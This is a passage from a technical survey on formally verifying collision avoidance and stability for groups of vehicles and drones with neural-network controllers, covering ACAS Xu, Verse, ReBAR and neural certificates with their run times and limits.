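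In one such encounter, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The system issues a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. Another case is more worrying because the system turns the ownship back into danger after it has already cleared the intruder's path. In a third, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this happens because the two values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

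The safety proof succeeded when the ownship was limited to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, around the speed of sound. It took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cells on a server with 128 virtual processors. Just below that range, at 964 ft/s, the original networks allow a collision, with the aircraft passing 498.5 ft apart. The proof covers only the rounded system and checks the distance once per second, so two aircraft closing head-on at more than 2,000 ft/s could cross the 1,000-ft collision zone between checks.

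Random simulation would have missed many of the failures. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters at a time and repeated this 100 times. Each batch averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the altitude difference was changing. A single batch with a changing altitude difference would probably have contained no collisions.

The method is fast because two aircraft can be described with few numbers. The coarsest grid has 1,267,200 collision cells. A second intruder anywhere within range could have about 46,000 positions, 240 headings and 12 speeds, which would multiply the number of cells by more than 100 million. The networks also have no inputs for a second intruder, so the designers would need a rule for choosing between intruders or combining the advisories. Equipping the existing intruder with ACAS Xu would increase the number of cells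 only fivefold, to account for the intruder's last advisory, and each step back would involve 25 pairs of earlier advisories instead of five. These are rough estimates based on the published grid.

### What Verse builds from a scenario

Verse is a Python library for scenarios in which several agents move and react to one another. Li, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *Verse* (2023). Li, Braught and colleagues defined precisely what its models mean and measured its speed again in a longer article, also called *Verse* (2026).

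Verse translates each scenario into a hybrid automaton, a model whose state changes in two ways. Within a mode, such as "cruise" or "change lane", the agents move continuously according to their physics. When a condition called a guard holds, an agent can jump to another mode, after which different physics may apply. The user supplies three things:

- **The map** contains the tracks that agents can follow. A two-lane road has four kinds of track: one along each lane and one for changing lanes in each direction.
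- **The sensors** determine what each agent knows about the others. A sensor can return a range, such as 10 to 12 metres, and Verse then allows a mode change if any value in the range would trigger it.
- **The decision code** is ordinary Python. In the highway example, a car moves left if another car on its track is between 6 and 8 metres ahead. Verse turns this "if" statement into a guard, and the map determines whether there is a lane to move into.

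The system's joint mode is a list of every agent's mode. With three modes each, four agents have 81 joint modes and ten have 59,049. Verse builds a tree from the set of starting states and adds joint modes only as the agents reach them. At each node, it moves every agent's set of states forward by a short time step and checks the guards. Each mode change that some state in the set allows becomes a new branch.

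To handle continuous motion, Verse usually simulates sample runs and estimates from them how far nearby trajectories can spread. This works even without equations for the vehicle's motion. But the estimate is statistical, so the computed set contains all the true behaviour only with high probability, which is a weaker guarantee than a mixed-integer program gives.

### Why mode changes multiply the branches

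In Verse, an agent's motion between mode changes depends only on its own state, so the work of propagating reachable sets grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The work of handling the agents' decisions grows faster.

The 2023 paper has an example with two drones on three figure-eight tracks, stacked one above the other. A drone that gets too close to the other on the same track moves to the track above or below. When the two meet on the middle track, each can move up or down, which makes four branches. Verse proved three of them safe and found a possible collision in the fourth. Every later meeting can split each of these branches again.

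Branches can also appear when the code allows only one response. If only some of the states in a set satisfy a guard, a vehicle may switch now or later depending on its actual state, so a sound analysis has to follow both cases. In a test from Zhu's *Parallelization and Incremental Algorithms in the Verse Hybrid System Verification Library* (2023), two thermostats produced a tree with 512 final branches.

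Verse changes one agent's mode at a time. If two agents can switch at the same instant, it explores both orders. The 2026 paper proves that the order makes no difference if no jump alters a continuous variable that another agent observes. Code that reads another agent's current track could still cause a problem, because the drones react only to a drone on their own track, and once one has left, the other may have no reason to move. Verse's tree might then omit the case in which both move at once, a familiar danger in real encounters.

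### Two to four vehicles braking in a line

The cleanest measurement in the 2026 paper uses a line of vehicles, each of which can cruise, brake or stand still. The first brakes at the start, and each of the others brakes when a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. The system is safe if no vehicle comes within a metre of the one in front. There is no neural network in the loop. Li and colleagues compared Verse with JuliaReach, which needs the complete automaton in advance. Both tools proved every case safe.

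| | 2 vehicles | 3 vehicles | 4 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible joint modes | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Joint modes Verse visited | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Verse, time | 1.8 s | 6.2 s | 21.5 s |
| JuliaReach, time | 77.5 s | 242.6 s | 446.8 s |
| Verse, smallest gap proved | 11.1 m | 7.7 m | 4.3 m |
| JuliaReach, smallest gap proved | 11.9 m | 11.9 m | 12.0 m |

Verse visits few of the joint modes, but each added vehicle multiplies its running time by about 3.5. Its speed advantage over JuliaReach falls from a factor of 42 to 21.

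Precision is a more urgent problem than running time. The true smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres, but the gap Verse can prove falls by 3.4 metres with each added vehicle. At that rate it would be about 0.8 metres for five vehicles, and Verse would raise a false alarm, although the run would take only about 75 seconds. The provable gap shrinks because Verse stores sets as boxes, with a separate range for each variable. Uncertainty about when one vehicle brakes passes to the vehicle behind and accumulates down the line.

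In a second comparison, also without a neural network, two cars change lanes on a three-lane road. Verse visited five joint modes and took 5.6 seconds. JuliaReach ran on the complete automaton, which had 11,025 modes and 122,580 transitions, and took 241 seconds.

The 2026 paper also contains these runs with different numbers of agents:

| Scenario | Joint modes explored | Time | Neural network in the loop |
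|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cars, three straight lanes | 5 | 3.8 s | No |
| 3 cars, three straight lanes | 5 | 6.2 s | No |
| 7 cars, five straight lanes | 37 | 90.4 s | No |
| 2 drones, stacked corridors | 5 | 5.7 s | Yes, for steering |
| 3 drones, stacked corridors | 7 | 12.2 s | Yes, for steering |

In the three-car and three-drone scenarios, only one agent reacts to the others, and in the seven-car scenario only three do. The number of agents therefore overstates how much interaction Verse had to analyse. The three-drone scenario is unsafe because the reacting drone can dodge into a forbidden zone.

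Looser reachable sets can add branches even when the number of agents stays the same. For three cars on a more complex road network, Li and colleagues replaced the usual method for continuous motion with NeuReach, which trains a neural network to predict the reachable set. NeuReach's looser sets satisfied guards that tighter ones did not, so the number of joint modes explored rose from 7 to 49 and the time rose from 41 seconds to 33 minutes.

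### Three to nine cars at an intersection

Zhu's thesis has a longer series, in which every car reacts and only the number of cars changes. The cars, which have no neural networks, cross a four-way intersection and change lanes when another car is close ahead. The table gives the results for the version with two lanes in each direction.

| Cars | Nodes in the tree | Final branches | Time, serial | Time, parallel |
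|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 19 s | 23 s |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 23 s | 26 s |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 27 s | 30 s |
| 6 | 20 | 6 | 92 s | 48 s |
| 7 | 91 | 20 | 524 s | 121 s |
| 8 | 91 | 20 | 584 s | 137 s |
| 9 | 91 | 20 | 670 s | 155 s |

The seventh car makes the serial run almost six times as long, while the eighth adds only 11%. The tree is the same size with seven, eight and nine cars, so the eighth and ninth presumably trigger no new lane changes. A growth rate fitted to the first five rows would badly overestimate the times in the last two, and a tenth car that triggered new lane changes could multiply the time again. Extra lanes made almost no difference.

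The parallel version analyses different branches on different processors. It is slightly slower for up to five cars, because there is little work to divide, and about 4.3 times faster for seven or more. *Parallel and incremental verification of hybrid automata with ray and verse* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports speedups of up to six times. That is a useful gain, but adding the seventh car alone increased the running time by roughly the same factor. Zhu also ran 12 cars in eight and a half minutes, but each car started from a single exact state, so the run simulated all the branches without proving anything about a range of starting states.

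Incremental verification saves results for use in later runs, so it can speed up repeat analyses as a design is adjusted, but not the first proof. In a scenario with seven cars, three of which react, repeating an identical analysis took 24 seconds, compared with 106 seconds for the parallel version alone. After a change to one car's starting position, the incremental version took 83 seconds and the parallel version alone took 100. After a change to one car's decision code, they took 148 and 153 seconds, respectively.

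### Neural networks inside Verse

In Verse, a neural network only steers the drones along their tracks, while ordinary code decides when they change track. Verse treats the network as part of the simulator and runs it on samples without analysing its neurons. The rise from 5.7 seconds with two drones to 12.2 seconds with three therefore does not show how running time would grow if a network interpreted the surroundings and its output determined an agent's next mode.

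Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues came closer to that case in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* by combining Verse with nnenum on ACAS Xu. Each second, nnenum determines which advisories the network could issue anywhere in the current set of states. Verse then moves the set forward under each of those advisories, and the cycle repeats with the new sets.

Two encounters were tested, with the ownship starting anywhere along a 2,000-ft line. In the first, the ownship flies at 148 ft/s and the intruder at 579 ft/s. None of the ownship's possible paths over 96 seconds met the intruder's, so the encounter was judged safe. In the second, the ownship flies at 690 ft/s and the intruder at 1,147 ft/s, and about half of the computed sets crossed the intruder's path. These crossings are only possible collisions, because the sets are over-approximations.

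The paper gives no running times, and the intruder never reacts to other aircraft. With one equipped aircraft, each set can split into at most five every second, one for each advisory. With two, it could split into up to 25, and with three, up to 125. In every branch, nnenum would have to analyse a network for each equipped aircraft.

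## Checking up to ten agents pair by pair

A proof about ten agents takes far less computation if engineers can split it into proofs about two or three agents at a time. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) computes what each agent can do from its own state and the states of its neighbours. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) checks for collisions between two agents at a time and reports run times for groups of up to ten. In both studies, neural networks control the agents directly, without advisories or programmed rules.

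### One agent and its neighbours

In Gates and colleagues' model, an agent's next state depends linearly on its own state, its control input and the states of its neighbours, which are the agents that influence it. The agent has a small ReLU network for each neighbour. Its control input is the sum of these networks' outputs, clipped to fixed limits.

The obvious way to compute forward reachable sets is to combine all the agents into one large system with one large network and run Reach-SDP, an existing tool for single systems. Gates and colleagues use this whole-system method as a baseline. Their own method rewrites the dynamics for each agent separately:

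1. Join the agent's state and its neighbours' states into one vector, and leave out everyone else.
2. Place the agent's networks side by side to form a single network that takes in this vector.
3. Add two ReLU layers that reproduce the cut-off at the control limits.
4. Compute a box that contains every state the agent could be in one step later.
5. Do the same for the other agents, and use the new boxes as the starting point for the next step.

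Computing each side of a box requires solving one semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with constraints on a whole matrix. The program replaces the ReLUs with quadratic inequalities, so it needs no binary variables. Every true output satisfies these inequalities, but so do some outputs the network cannot produce, so the boxes are over-approximations.

The main test is a platoon in which each vehicle follows the one in front. A vehicle's state consists of its speed, acceleration and the error in its following distance. Each vehicle's network has two hidden layers of 15 neurons. The table gives the times in seconds.

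| Vehicles | Agent by agent | Whole system at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 7.04 | 75.39 |
| 3 | 11.60 | 562.94 |
| 4 | 14.17 | 3,636.62 |
| 5 | 20.82 | 41,025.05 |

With five vehicles, the whole-system method takes more than 11 hours and the agent-by-agent method takes 21 seconds. Gates and colleagues report that both produce the same bounds. The agent-by-agent method needs about four seconds per vehicle because its programs stay the same size however long the platoon is. By the paper's formulas, each program uses a matrix with 39 rows, whereas the same construction for all five vehicles together would use one with about 176 rows.

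The longest platoon has nine vehicles, and the analysis covers five steps of a tenth of a second, or half a second of driving. The other test is a power network with four generation areas in a row, each adjusting its output to keep the frequency steady. Each area has four state variables and, for each adjacent area, a neural network with two layers of ten neurons. This analysis covers three steps of one second. Gates and colleagues give no run time for the nine vehicles or the power network. In both tests they plot the reachable sets but do not prove a safety requirement.

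The saving depends on each agent having few neighbours. A vehicle in the platoon has one, and an area in the power network has at most two. If every agent reacted to every other, the vector in step 1 would contain the whole group's state, and each agent's program would grow with the number of agents.

### Passing on the left or on the right

Dong and colleagues point out that forward reachable sets are poorly suited to agents that avoid each other well. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, without ever touching it. The tools usually store reachable sets as convex shapes, and a convex shape that contains positions on both sides of the obstacle also overlaps the obstacle, so the verifier reports a collision that cannot happen.

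Dong and colleagues demonstrated this with one moving agent and one stationary agent. They merged the two controllers into a single system and computed its forward reachable sets. The sets overlapped the stationary agent, although none of the simulated paths touched it. Dividing the starting area into smaller pieces can reduce such false alarms, but each piece needs its own analysis.

The alternative is to start from the collision and work backwards, as Bak and Tran did for one equipped drone. *Backward Reachability for Neural Feedback Loops* recommends this direction especially for avoiding obstacles. Several moving agents make it harder, because two agents can collide anywhere. If we traced the possible collisions backwards on an ordinary map, they would cover practically the whole map.

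### One program for each side of a polygon

Dong and colleagues' method, ReBAR (relative backward reachability), records only one agent's position relative to the other's. In these coordinates, every collision falls within one small region around zero, called the collision set, wherever on the map it happens. The relative backprojection set contains the relative positions from which the agents' networks can cause a collision one step later.

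This set can have an irregular shape, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon. For each side, or facet, it picks a direction and solves one mixed-integer linear program. The program finds the state farthest in that direction among all those that lead to a collision at the next step, and ReBAR places the side there. The constraints are the equations of motion and both agents' networks, with a switch for each undecided ReLU.

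A straight line has only two directions, so two programs are enough. Let p be the second robot's position relative to the first, and count any p between −1 and 1 as a collision. Suppose the networks drive the robots apart, so that p becomes 1.5p after one step. The smallest p that leads to a collision is then −2/3 and the largest is 2/3. This range lies inside the collision set, so the robots can only collide if they have already collided. If the networks halved the distance instead, the range would run from −2 to 2. Robots 1.5 apart would collide at the next step, so the proof would fail.

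The polygon is also convex, but its convexity does not cause the same false alarms. If every state that leads to a collision is already in the convex collision set, then a polygon with sides parallel to that set's sides also fits inside the set.

### From one step to every step

ReBAR declares a pair safe if the polygon lies inside the collision set. The programs look only one step ahead, but the result has no time limit, by induction:

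1. The agents start outside the collision set.
2. The polygon lies inside the collision set, so the agents are also outside the polygon.
3. The polygon contains every position that leads to a collision at the next step, so the agents do not collide at the next step.
4. They are therefore outside the collision set again, and the argument repeats.

For a larger group, the extended method, ReBAR-MA, runs this test on every pair of agents. If every pair passes and no pair starts in a collision, no two agents ever collide.

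The programs cover a bounded region of states, and the induction assumes that the agents stay in it. Like Bak and Tran's proof, the induction also does not rule out collisions between steps. In one of the experiments, an agent can move up to one unit along each axis per step, and two agents touch when their centres are one unit apart. Their relative position could go from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1) in one step. Both positions are outside the collision set, but halfway between them the centres are only 0.78 units apart.

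The test is harder to pass for vehicles with momentum. If two fast vehicles are heading towards each other just outside the collision set, they may be unable to stop within one step, whatever their networks do. The polygon then extends beyond the collision set, and the proof fails even if the vehicles would never reach that situation. A set that included speeds as well as positions could exclude such cases, but it would have more dimensions.

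### Checking while the agents move

A pair that fails the test may still be safe in most positions. For such pairs, ReBAR keeps the polygon for use during operation. At each step, a small linear program determines whether the agents' current positions, allowing for measurement error, could lie inside the polygon. If they cannot, the agents will not collide at the next step. The program contains no neural network, so solving it takes only about a millisecond.

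To check further ahead, ReBAR treats the first polygon as the new collision set and computes the positions that lead into it. Each additional step takes about as long as the first. An alarm may be false, and the check does not provide a safe alternative action.

Dong and colleagues tested this on two agents whose networks imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a standard hand-written method for avoiding collisions. They trained the networks on a million examples and reached a low average error, but the pair failed the offline test. The polygon extends beyond the collision set where the second agent is below and to the right of the first. From there, the agents' paths to their goals tend to cross. The test allowed a measurement error of half a unit in each coordinate, which is as large as an agent's radius. This allowance may account for part of the unsafe region.

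Two million simulations found a smaller unsafe region inside the polygon. Dong and colleagues think the rest of the polygon includes dangerous positions that the simulations missed, but the polygon is an over-approximation, so it can't show how much of that remaining area is actually unsafe.

### Run times for two to ten agents

The scaling test uses different networks, each with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. They imitate a vector field, which assigns a direction of travel to each position. The first two columns of times come from the paper, and the last column is the time per pair multiplied by the number of pairs.

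| Agents | Pairs | Offline, per pair | Online, per pair | Offline, all pairs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 201.50 s | 1.49 ms | 3 min |
| 3 | 3 | 239.46 s | 1.39 ms | 12 min |
| 4 | 6 | 217.77 s | 1.40 ms | 22 min |
| 5 | 10 | 201.97 s | 1.31 ms | 34 min |
| 6 | 15 | 265.23 s | 1.59 ms | 1 h 6 min |
| 7 | 21 | 260.43 s | 1.38 ms | 1 h 31 min |
| 8 | 28 | 251.47 s | 1.52 ms | 1 h 57 min |
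| 9 | 36 | 300.60 s | 1.35 ms | 3 h |
| 10 | 45 | 321.68 s | 1.60 ms | 4 h 1 min |

Going from two agents to ten multiplies the total work by 72, because there are 45 times as many pairs and each pair takes 1.6 times as long on average. With 45 equally fast computers, the ten-agent analysis would take under six minutes. The online checks for all 45 pairs take about 72 milliseconds when run one after another.

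The time per pair rises slowly because each program contains only two networks, with a total of 80 hidden neurons whether the group has two agents or ten. A single program for all ten agents would contain 400. The input grows with the group because every network takes in the state of all the agents, which adds variables and can leave more neurons undecided. The networks also differ between group sizes, which may be why five agents take no longer per pair than two.

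A hundred agents would form 4,950 pairs. Checking them one after another at 322 seconds each would take 18 days, and probably longer because each network would have ten times as many inputs.

These are times for computing polygons, and most of the runs did not end in a safety proof:

| Case | Offline time per pair | Result of the offline test |
|---|---|---|
| One moving agent, one stationary | Not reported | Proved safe |
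| Two agents imitating Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles | 11.2 s | Not proved safe |
| The same, but controlling acceleration | 9.7 s | Not reported |
| Two to ten agents following vector fields | 202 to 322 s | Not reported |

Dong and colleagues did not train the agents in the scaling test to avoid each other, so there was little reason to expect a proof that they would. In the ten-agent group, the online check flags positions from which simulated agents collide. The test therefore measures how long it takes to analyze 45 pairs, but the paper does not prove that ten learned controllers avoid one another.

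### What each pair's program leaves open

When ReBAR checks agents 1 and 2 in a group of ten, the other eight can be anywhere in the region. Their positions affect the result because both networks take them as inputs. If agent 3's presence could make agent 1 swerve into agent 2, the program for agents 1 and 2 covers that case. The pairwise proof is therefore sound for the whole group.

It also makes false alarms more likely as the group grows. The program includes arrangements that cannot occur, such as agent 3 standing on top of agent 1, where the networks may behave strangely. The induction would allow adding the constraint that no two agents currently overlap, but being outside a square is not a convex condition, so each extra pair would need its own switches.

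ReBAR requires linear equations of motion, which rules out an accurate model of a turning aircraft. Later work has extended backward analysis to nonlinear motion, but for a single feedback loop rather than a group of agents. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encloses the backward set in a box by finding the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable, and notes that no scalable algorithm computes the set directly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes states that may reach a target from states that must reach it. An outer approximation of the first set helps prove that a system avoids a danger. To prove that a system reaches a goal, a verifier needs an inner approximation, which contains only states certain to get there. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) computes such inner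 approximations.

Network size is another limit. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) states that set-based methods are practical for controllers with hundreds of neurons, while the planners it studies have millions. It therefore leaves the planner unverified and proves properties of a small controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path. ReBAR's networks have 40 hidden neurons each, well within that range. But they receive the exact or slightly noisy state of every agent, whereas real robots usually observe only what is nearby. Dong and colleagues leave local observation to future work.

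### When every pair has an escape but the group does not

Pairwise reasoning can fail if the controllers are not yet fixed. Under many methods, two vehicles count as safe if some manoeuvre would keep them apart. With three vehicles, the manoeuvre that keeps one pair apart may endanger another pair.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three air taxis. One flies at 110 knots towards two others about 1.3 km ahead. The taxis can't stop in the air, and they turn by less than six degrees a second. Any two of them could keep a safe distance if the third weren't there, but when all three fly together, the separation falls below the limit even though each taxi is trying to avoid the others. Researchers call a state that is safe for every pair but unsafe for the group a leaky corner.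 *DeepReach* (2020) computes the unsafe states for a pursuer and two evaders and finds that they typically include some that are safe for each pair alone.

Computing the exact safe set is much harder for three taxis than for two, because the grid of states grows with each variable and a third taxi raises the number of variables from five to nine.

A vehicle using a pairwise manoeuvre can be sure of avoiding only one other vehicle. In *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) show how to guarantee safety for three vehicles within this limit by dividing responsibility among them. Their program assigns vehicle 1 to avoid vehicle 2, vehicle 2 to avoid vehicle 3, and vehicle 3 to avoid vehicle 1, which covers all three pairs. The guarantee does not extend beyond three vehicles, because each vehicle can cover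 only one pair, while four vehicles form six pairs and ten form 45.

Choi and colleagues instead try to keep such conflicts from arising. They prove that an agent has a safe course of action as long as at most one other agent is within a certain range (4,600 ft for a safety distance of 2,200 ft). They then train the agents to avoid having more than one other agent within that range. The proof is from one agent's viewpoint, so it does not rule out that the agent's neighbours interfere with one another.

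### Adding up small risks

Splitting a group into pairs works less well for bounding probabilities, because small risks add up. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* estimates the chance that drones on a 20 × 20 grid collide, using decision trees in place of their networks. It sums the collision probabilities of all the pairs to get an upper limit on the probability that any two drones collide. The analysis took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

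For seven drones, the risks of the 21 pairs add up to 0.41%, close to the 0.38% found in simulation and below the paper's limit of 1%. For ten drones, 45 pairs at about 0.03% each would add up to 1.35%, so the group would fail the test even though every pair is very safe.

Errors add up in the same way. Each pair's figure relies on a statistical model of how the other drones behave, and the paper puts the resulting error at up to 0.08 percentage points. Over 21 pairs, the error alone could reach 1.68 points, yet the paper concludes that the total would still be well below 1%.

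### Eight drones that exchange their reachable sets

Online pairwise checks have also worked outdoors, without neural networks. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones. Each drone computes a box containing the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcasts it, and compares it with the seven boxes it receives. If its box overlaps another, it brakes and hovers. Because each drone checks its box against every other drone's, the work per drone grows in proportion to the size of the swarm.

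The cycle takes about half a second, most of it radio transmission. Computing a box takes about 5 milliseconds, and comparing two boxes takes less than 1 millisecond. From the timings in the first round of flights, Phillips and colleagues calculate that the onboard computer could handle 3,968 drones. Comparisons took longer in the second round, and the same formula with those timings gives about 630 drones. The radio would fail long before the number of drones reached either figure, since only about 60% of messages arrived even with eight drones.

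To compensate for lost messages, the researchers send new boxes often enough that five have either arrived or been lost before a predicted collision. If each message independently has a 40% chance of being lost, at least one of the five arrives with 99% probability. In the flights, the drones detected all 140 deliberately provoked conflicts, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened.

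The boxes come from a simple motion model that extends each drone's current velocity, with a margin for error. If a learned controller suddenly changed a drone's course, the drone could leave its box. To cover this, the box would have to include every position the network might steer the drone to in the next four seconds, and computing that on board would take much longer than 5 milliseconds.

### Deadlock

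If both agents in a pair always stand still, their relative position does not change, so the backprojection set is the same as the collision set and ReBAR classifies the pair as safe. Liveness is a separate property, which *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025) defines as robots continuously making progress and stopping only at their goals.

Checking pairs in isolation cannot establish liveness for a group. Suppose three robots meet at a junction, and A gives way to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two can pass, because one waits while the other goes, but if all three arrive together, they all wait forever. Letting the third robot be anywhere, as ReBAR does, would not establish liveness either. The check would find states in which A waits for B, but whether that wait ends depends on C.

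Connectivity is another property of the whole group. Two drones out of radio range of each other may still communicate through a third, so the distance between any one pair doesn't show whether the network is connected.

The decision-tree analysis puts the probability of deadlock among five drones at 0.8%, but this figure again depends on the statistical models of the other drones. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, design the controller so that it is guaranteed to avoid deadlock. Each agent stays on its path and speeds up or slows down according to the motion of those nearby. When several agents are about to reach the same spot, small differences in their arrival times grow until the order in which they pass is settled. Head-on encounters still require a new path.

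Sinhmar and colleagues derive conditions on sensing range, response times and acceleration under which groups of any finite size avoid collisions, deadlock and livelock, in which agents keep adjusting their motion without making progress. The proof relies on the equations of their controller, so it does not apply to a trained network that behaves similarly.

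## Vehicle platoons and drone formations with reusable neural certificates

Checking a group pair by pair takes more work with each added agent. In a platoon, each vehicle reacts mainly to the vehicles next to it, and its surroundings look much the same at every position in the line. A proof about one vehicle and its neighbours can therefore be reused for many others. These proofs use neural certificates, which are trained functions that must be verified to satisfy certain inequalities. If they do, the system is safe or stable.

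### What a certificate has to satisfy

Engineers have long used Lyapunov functions to prove stability. A Lyapunov function gives each state a score, V, which is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If the score falls at every step, the system settles towards the desired state. For example, suppose a vehicle's spacing error x halves at every step, and let V = |x|. The score also halves at every step, so it falls for every x except zero. Two ReLUs can compute this score, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

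A barrier function proves safety instead. Its score, h, must meet three conditions:

- h is at least zero at every permitted start.
- h is negative in every dangerous state.
- While h is at least zero, its rate of change plus λh is positive, where λ is a positive constant.

The third condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so the system never crosses into a dangerous state.

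For complicated machines, a neural network can learn such a function from sampled states. The inequalities might still fail between the samples, so a solver then has to prove that they hold for all states, as Abate (2025) explains in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. A verifier such as Marabou searches a region for a state that violates an inequality. If it finds one, training resumes with extra samples from around that state, and this repeats until no violation remains. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which divides the region into boxes, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

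Each check covers a single time step, but the result holds for any number of steps by the same kind of induction as in the pairwise method, so the cost of verification does not grow with the time horizon. It still grows with the number of agents if one certificate takes the whole group's state as input. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) identifies network size and the number of state variables as the two main limits on checking a barrier function.

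### One score per vehicle

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each agent its own score, which depends only on that agent's state. The scores have to satisfy

Vᵢ(next) ≤ γᵢᵢVᵢ + Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|

where the sum runs over agent i's neighbours and dᵢ is an outside disturbance. The weights γ measure how strongly each score affects the next one. For every agent, they must add up to at most 1 − ε, for some fixed ε above zero.

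Suppose the weights are 0.5 on a vehicle's own score and 0.4 on the score of the vehicle ahead, and ψ is 1. If M is the largest score in the platoon, no vehicle's next score can exceed 0.9M plus the disturbance. If no disturbance exceeds 1, the scores after k steps are at most 0.9ᵏM + 10. The number of vehicles does not appear in this bound, so nobody has to analyse the joint state.

The bound establishes a form of string stability, the requirement that disturbances do not grow as they travel along the chain. Without it, a small change of speed at the front can turn into a stop-and-go wave further back. If the first vehicle's score stays at 10, the weights above limit the next vehicle's score to 8 in the long run and the one after that to 6.4. Weights of 0.6 and 0.5 would instead allow scores of 12.5, then 15.6, and more than 90 for the tenth vehicle behind the first. Each vehicle would still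 be stable on its own, because 0.6 is less than 1.

The certificate guarantees only that deviations stay within a limit that does not depend on the length of the platoon. A vehicle could still deviate more than the one ahead. Zhou and colleagues tested in simulation whether this happens, using slowly varying speed disturbances of 7 m/s. Speed errors grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next under the original controller, while the largest factor under the certified controller was 0.993. String stability also does not rule out collisions, since a deviation within the limit may still be larger than the gap between two vehicles.

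The platoons mix automated vehicles with human-driven ones, whose exact equations of motion are unknown. The researchers train a network to predict the motion and measure its largest error on a grid of states. They then require the inequality to hold with a margin large enough to cover the error, including between grid points. The margin depends on how sharply the true motion can change from one state to a nearby one. The method treats this as known, which is a strong assumption for a human driver.

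The margin makes the condition impossible to satisfy at the desired state. Every score is zero there, so the right-hand side minus the margin is negative, but scores cannot be negative. A check therefore has to exempt a small region around the desired state, so at best it proves that errors become small, not that they reach zero.

### Times for platoons, drones and microgrids

The study covers vehicle platoons, drone formations and microgrids. Each drone follows the leader or the drone ahead, and the connected inverters in a microgrid must keep a common electrical frequency. The full method trains and verifies everything from scratch, while the reduced method works on only one agent of each structurally distinct kind. Times are in seconds, averaged over three runs, with a limit of four hours.

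| System | Agents | Full method, total | Reduced method, training | Reduced method, verification | Reduced method, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 | 1,066 | 41 | 1,108 |
| Platoon | 50 | timeout | 1,072 | 47 | 1,108 |
| Drones | 6 | timeout | 411 | 785 | 1,200 |
| Drones | 20 | timeout | 414 | 791 | 1,210 |
| Microgrid | 10 | timeout | 392 | 521 | 920 |
| Microgrid | 50 | timeout | 436 | 614 | 1,051 |

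Most of the 1,108 seconds that Zhou and colleagues describe as verification time for 50 vehicles was training time. Verification alone took 47 seconds, hardly more than for ten vehicles.

Training is a more likely cause of the timeouts than verification, because a counterexample for any one agent sends the whole group back for another round. The full method verified ten vehicles in 138 seconds. Since the inequalities are local, 50 vehicles should need about five times as many checks, or roughly 690 seconds, so the timeouts do not show that verification time grows exponentially. Total time can still rise abruptly. In a separate test, the full method handled four drones in 706 seconds, but six drones exceeded the four-hour limit, which is at least 20 times as long.

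That separate test added new agents to a group that already had certificates:

| | Platoon, 5 vehicles added to 5 | Drones, 1 added to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification from scratch | 236 s | 505 s |
| Verification with reuse | 61 s | 108 s |
| Training and verification from scratch | 1,868 s | 706 s |
| Training and verification with reuse | 1,653 s | 360 s |

Reuse is possible because existing agents do not react to new ones. If each vehicle responds only to the one ahead, a vehicle that joins at the back changes nothing for the others, and only its own inequalities need checking. The platoon's verification time falls by 74%, but total time falls by only 12% because the new vehicles still need training. The 236 seconds is also an uncertain baseline, since the same method took 138 seconds for ten vehicles in the first test.

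### From three vehicles to 300

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, add a barrier function for each agent, so that the certificates cover both reaching a goal and avoiding collisions. Each barrier function takes as input the states of the agent and a limited number of neighbours within range. The researchers trained three vehicles to follow a leader and checked the certificates with Marabou.

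| Following vehicles | Training and verification from scratch | Reuse of the three-vehicle certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,223 s | 2,223 s |
| 6 | 7,207 s | not reported |
| 30 | timeout | 2,223 s |
| 300 | timeout | 2,223 s |

Starting from scratch takes 3.2 times as long for six vehicles as for three. The last column repeats one measurement three times because reusing certificates involves no new training or checking. Whether the certificates cover 300 vehicles therefore depends entirely on whether the argument for copying them is correct.

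The certified controller's error in tracking the desired speed is about 12% larger than the original's. Its average time to collision, a measure of the safety margin, is about 2% longer.

### When a proof can be copied

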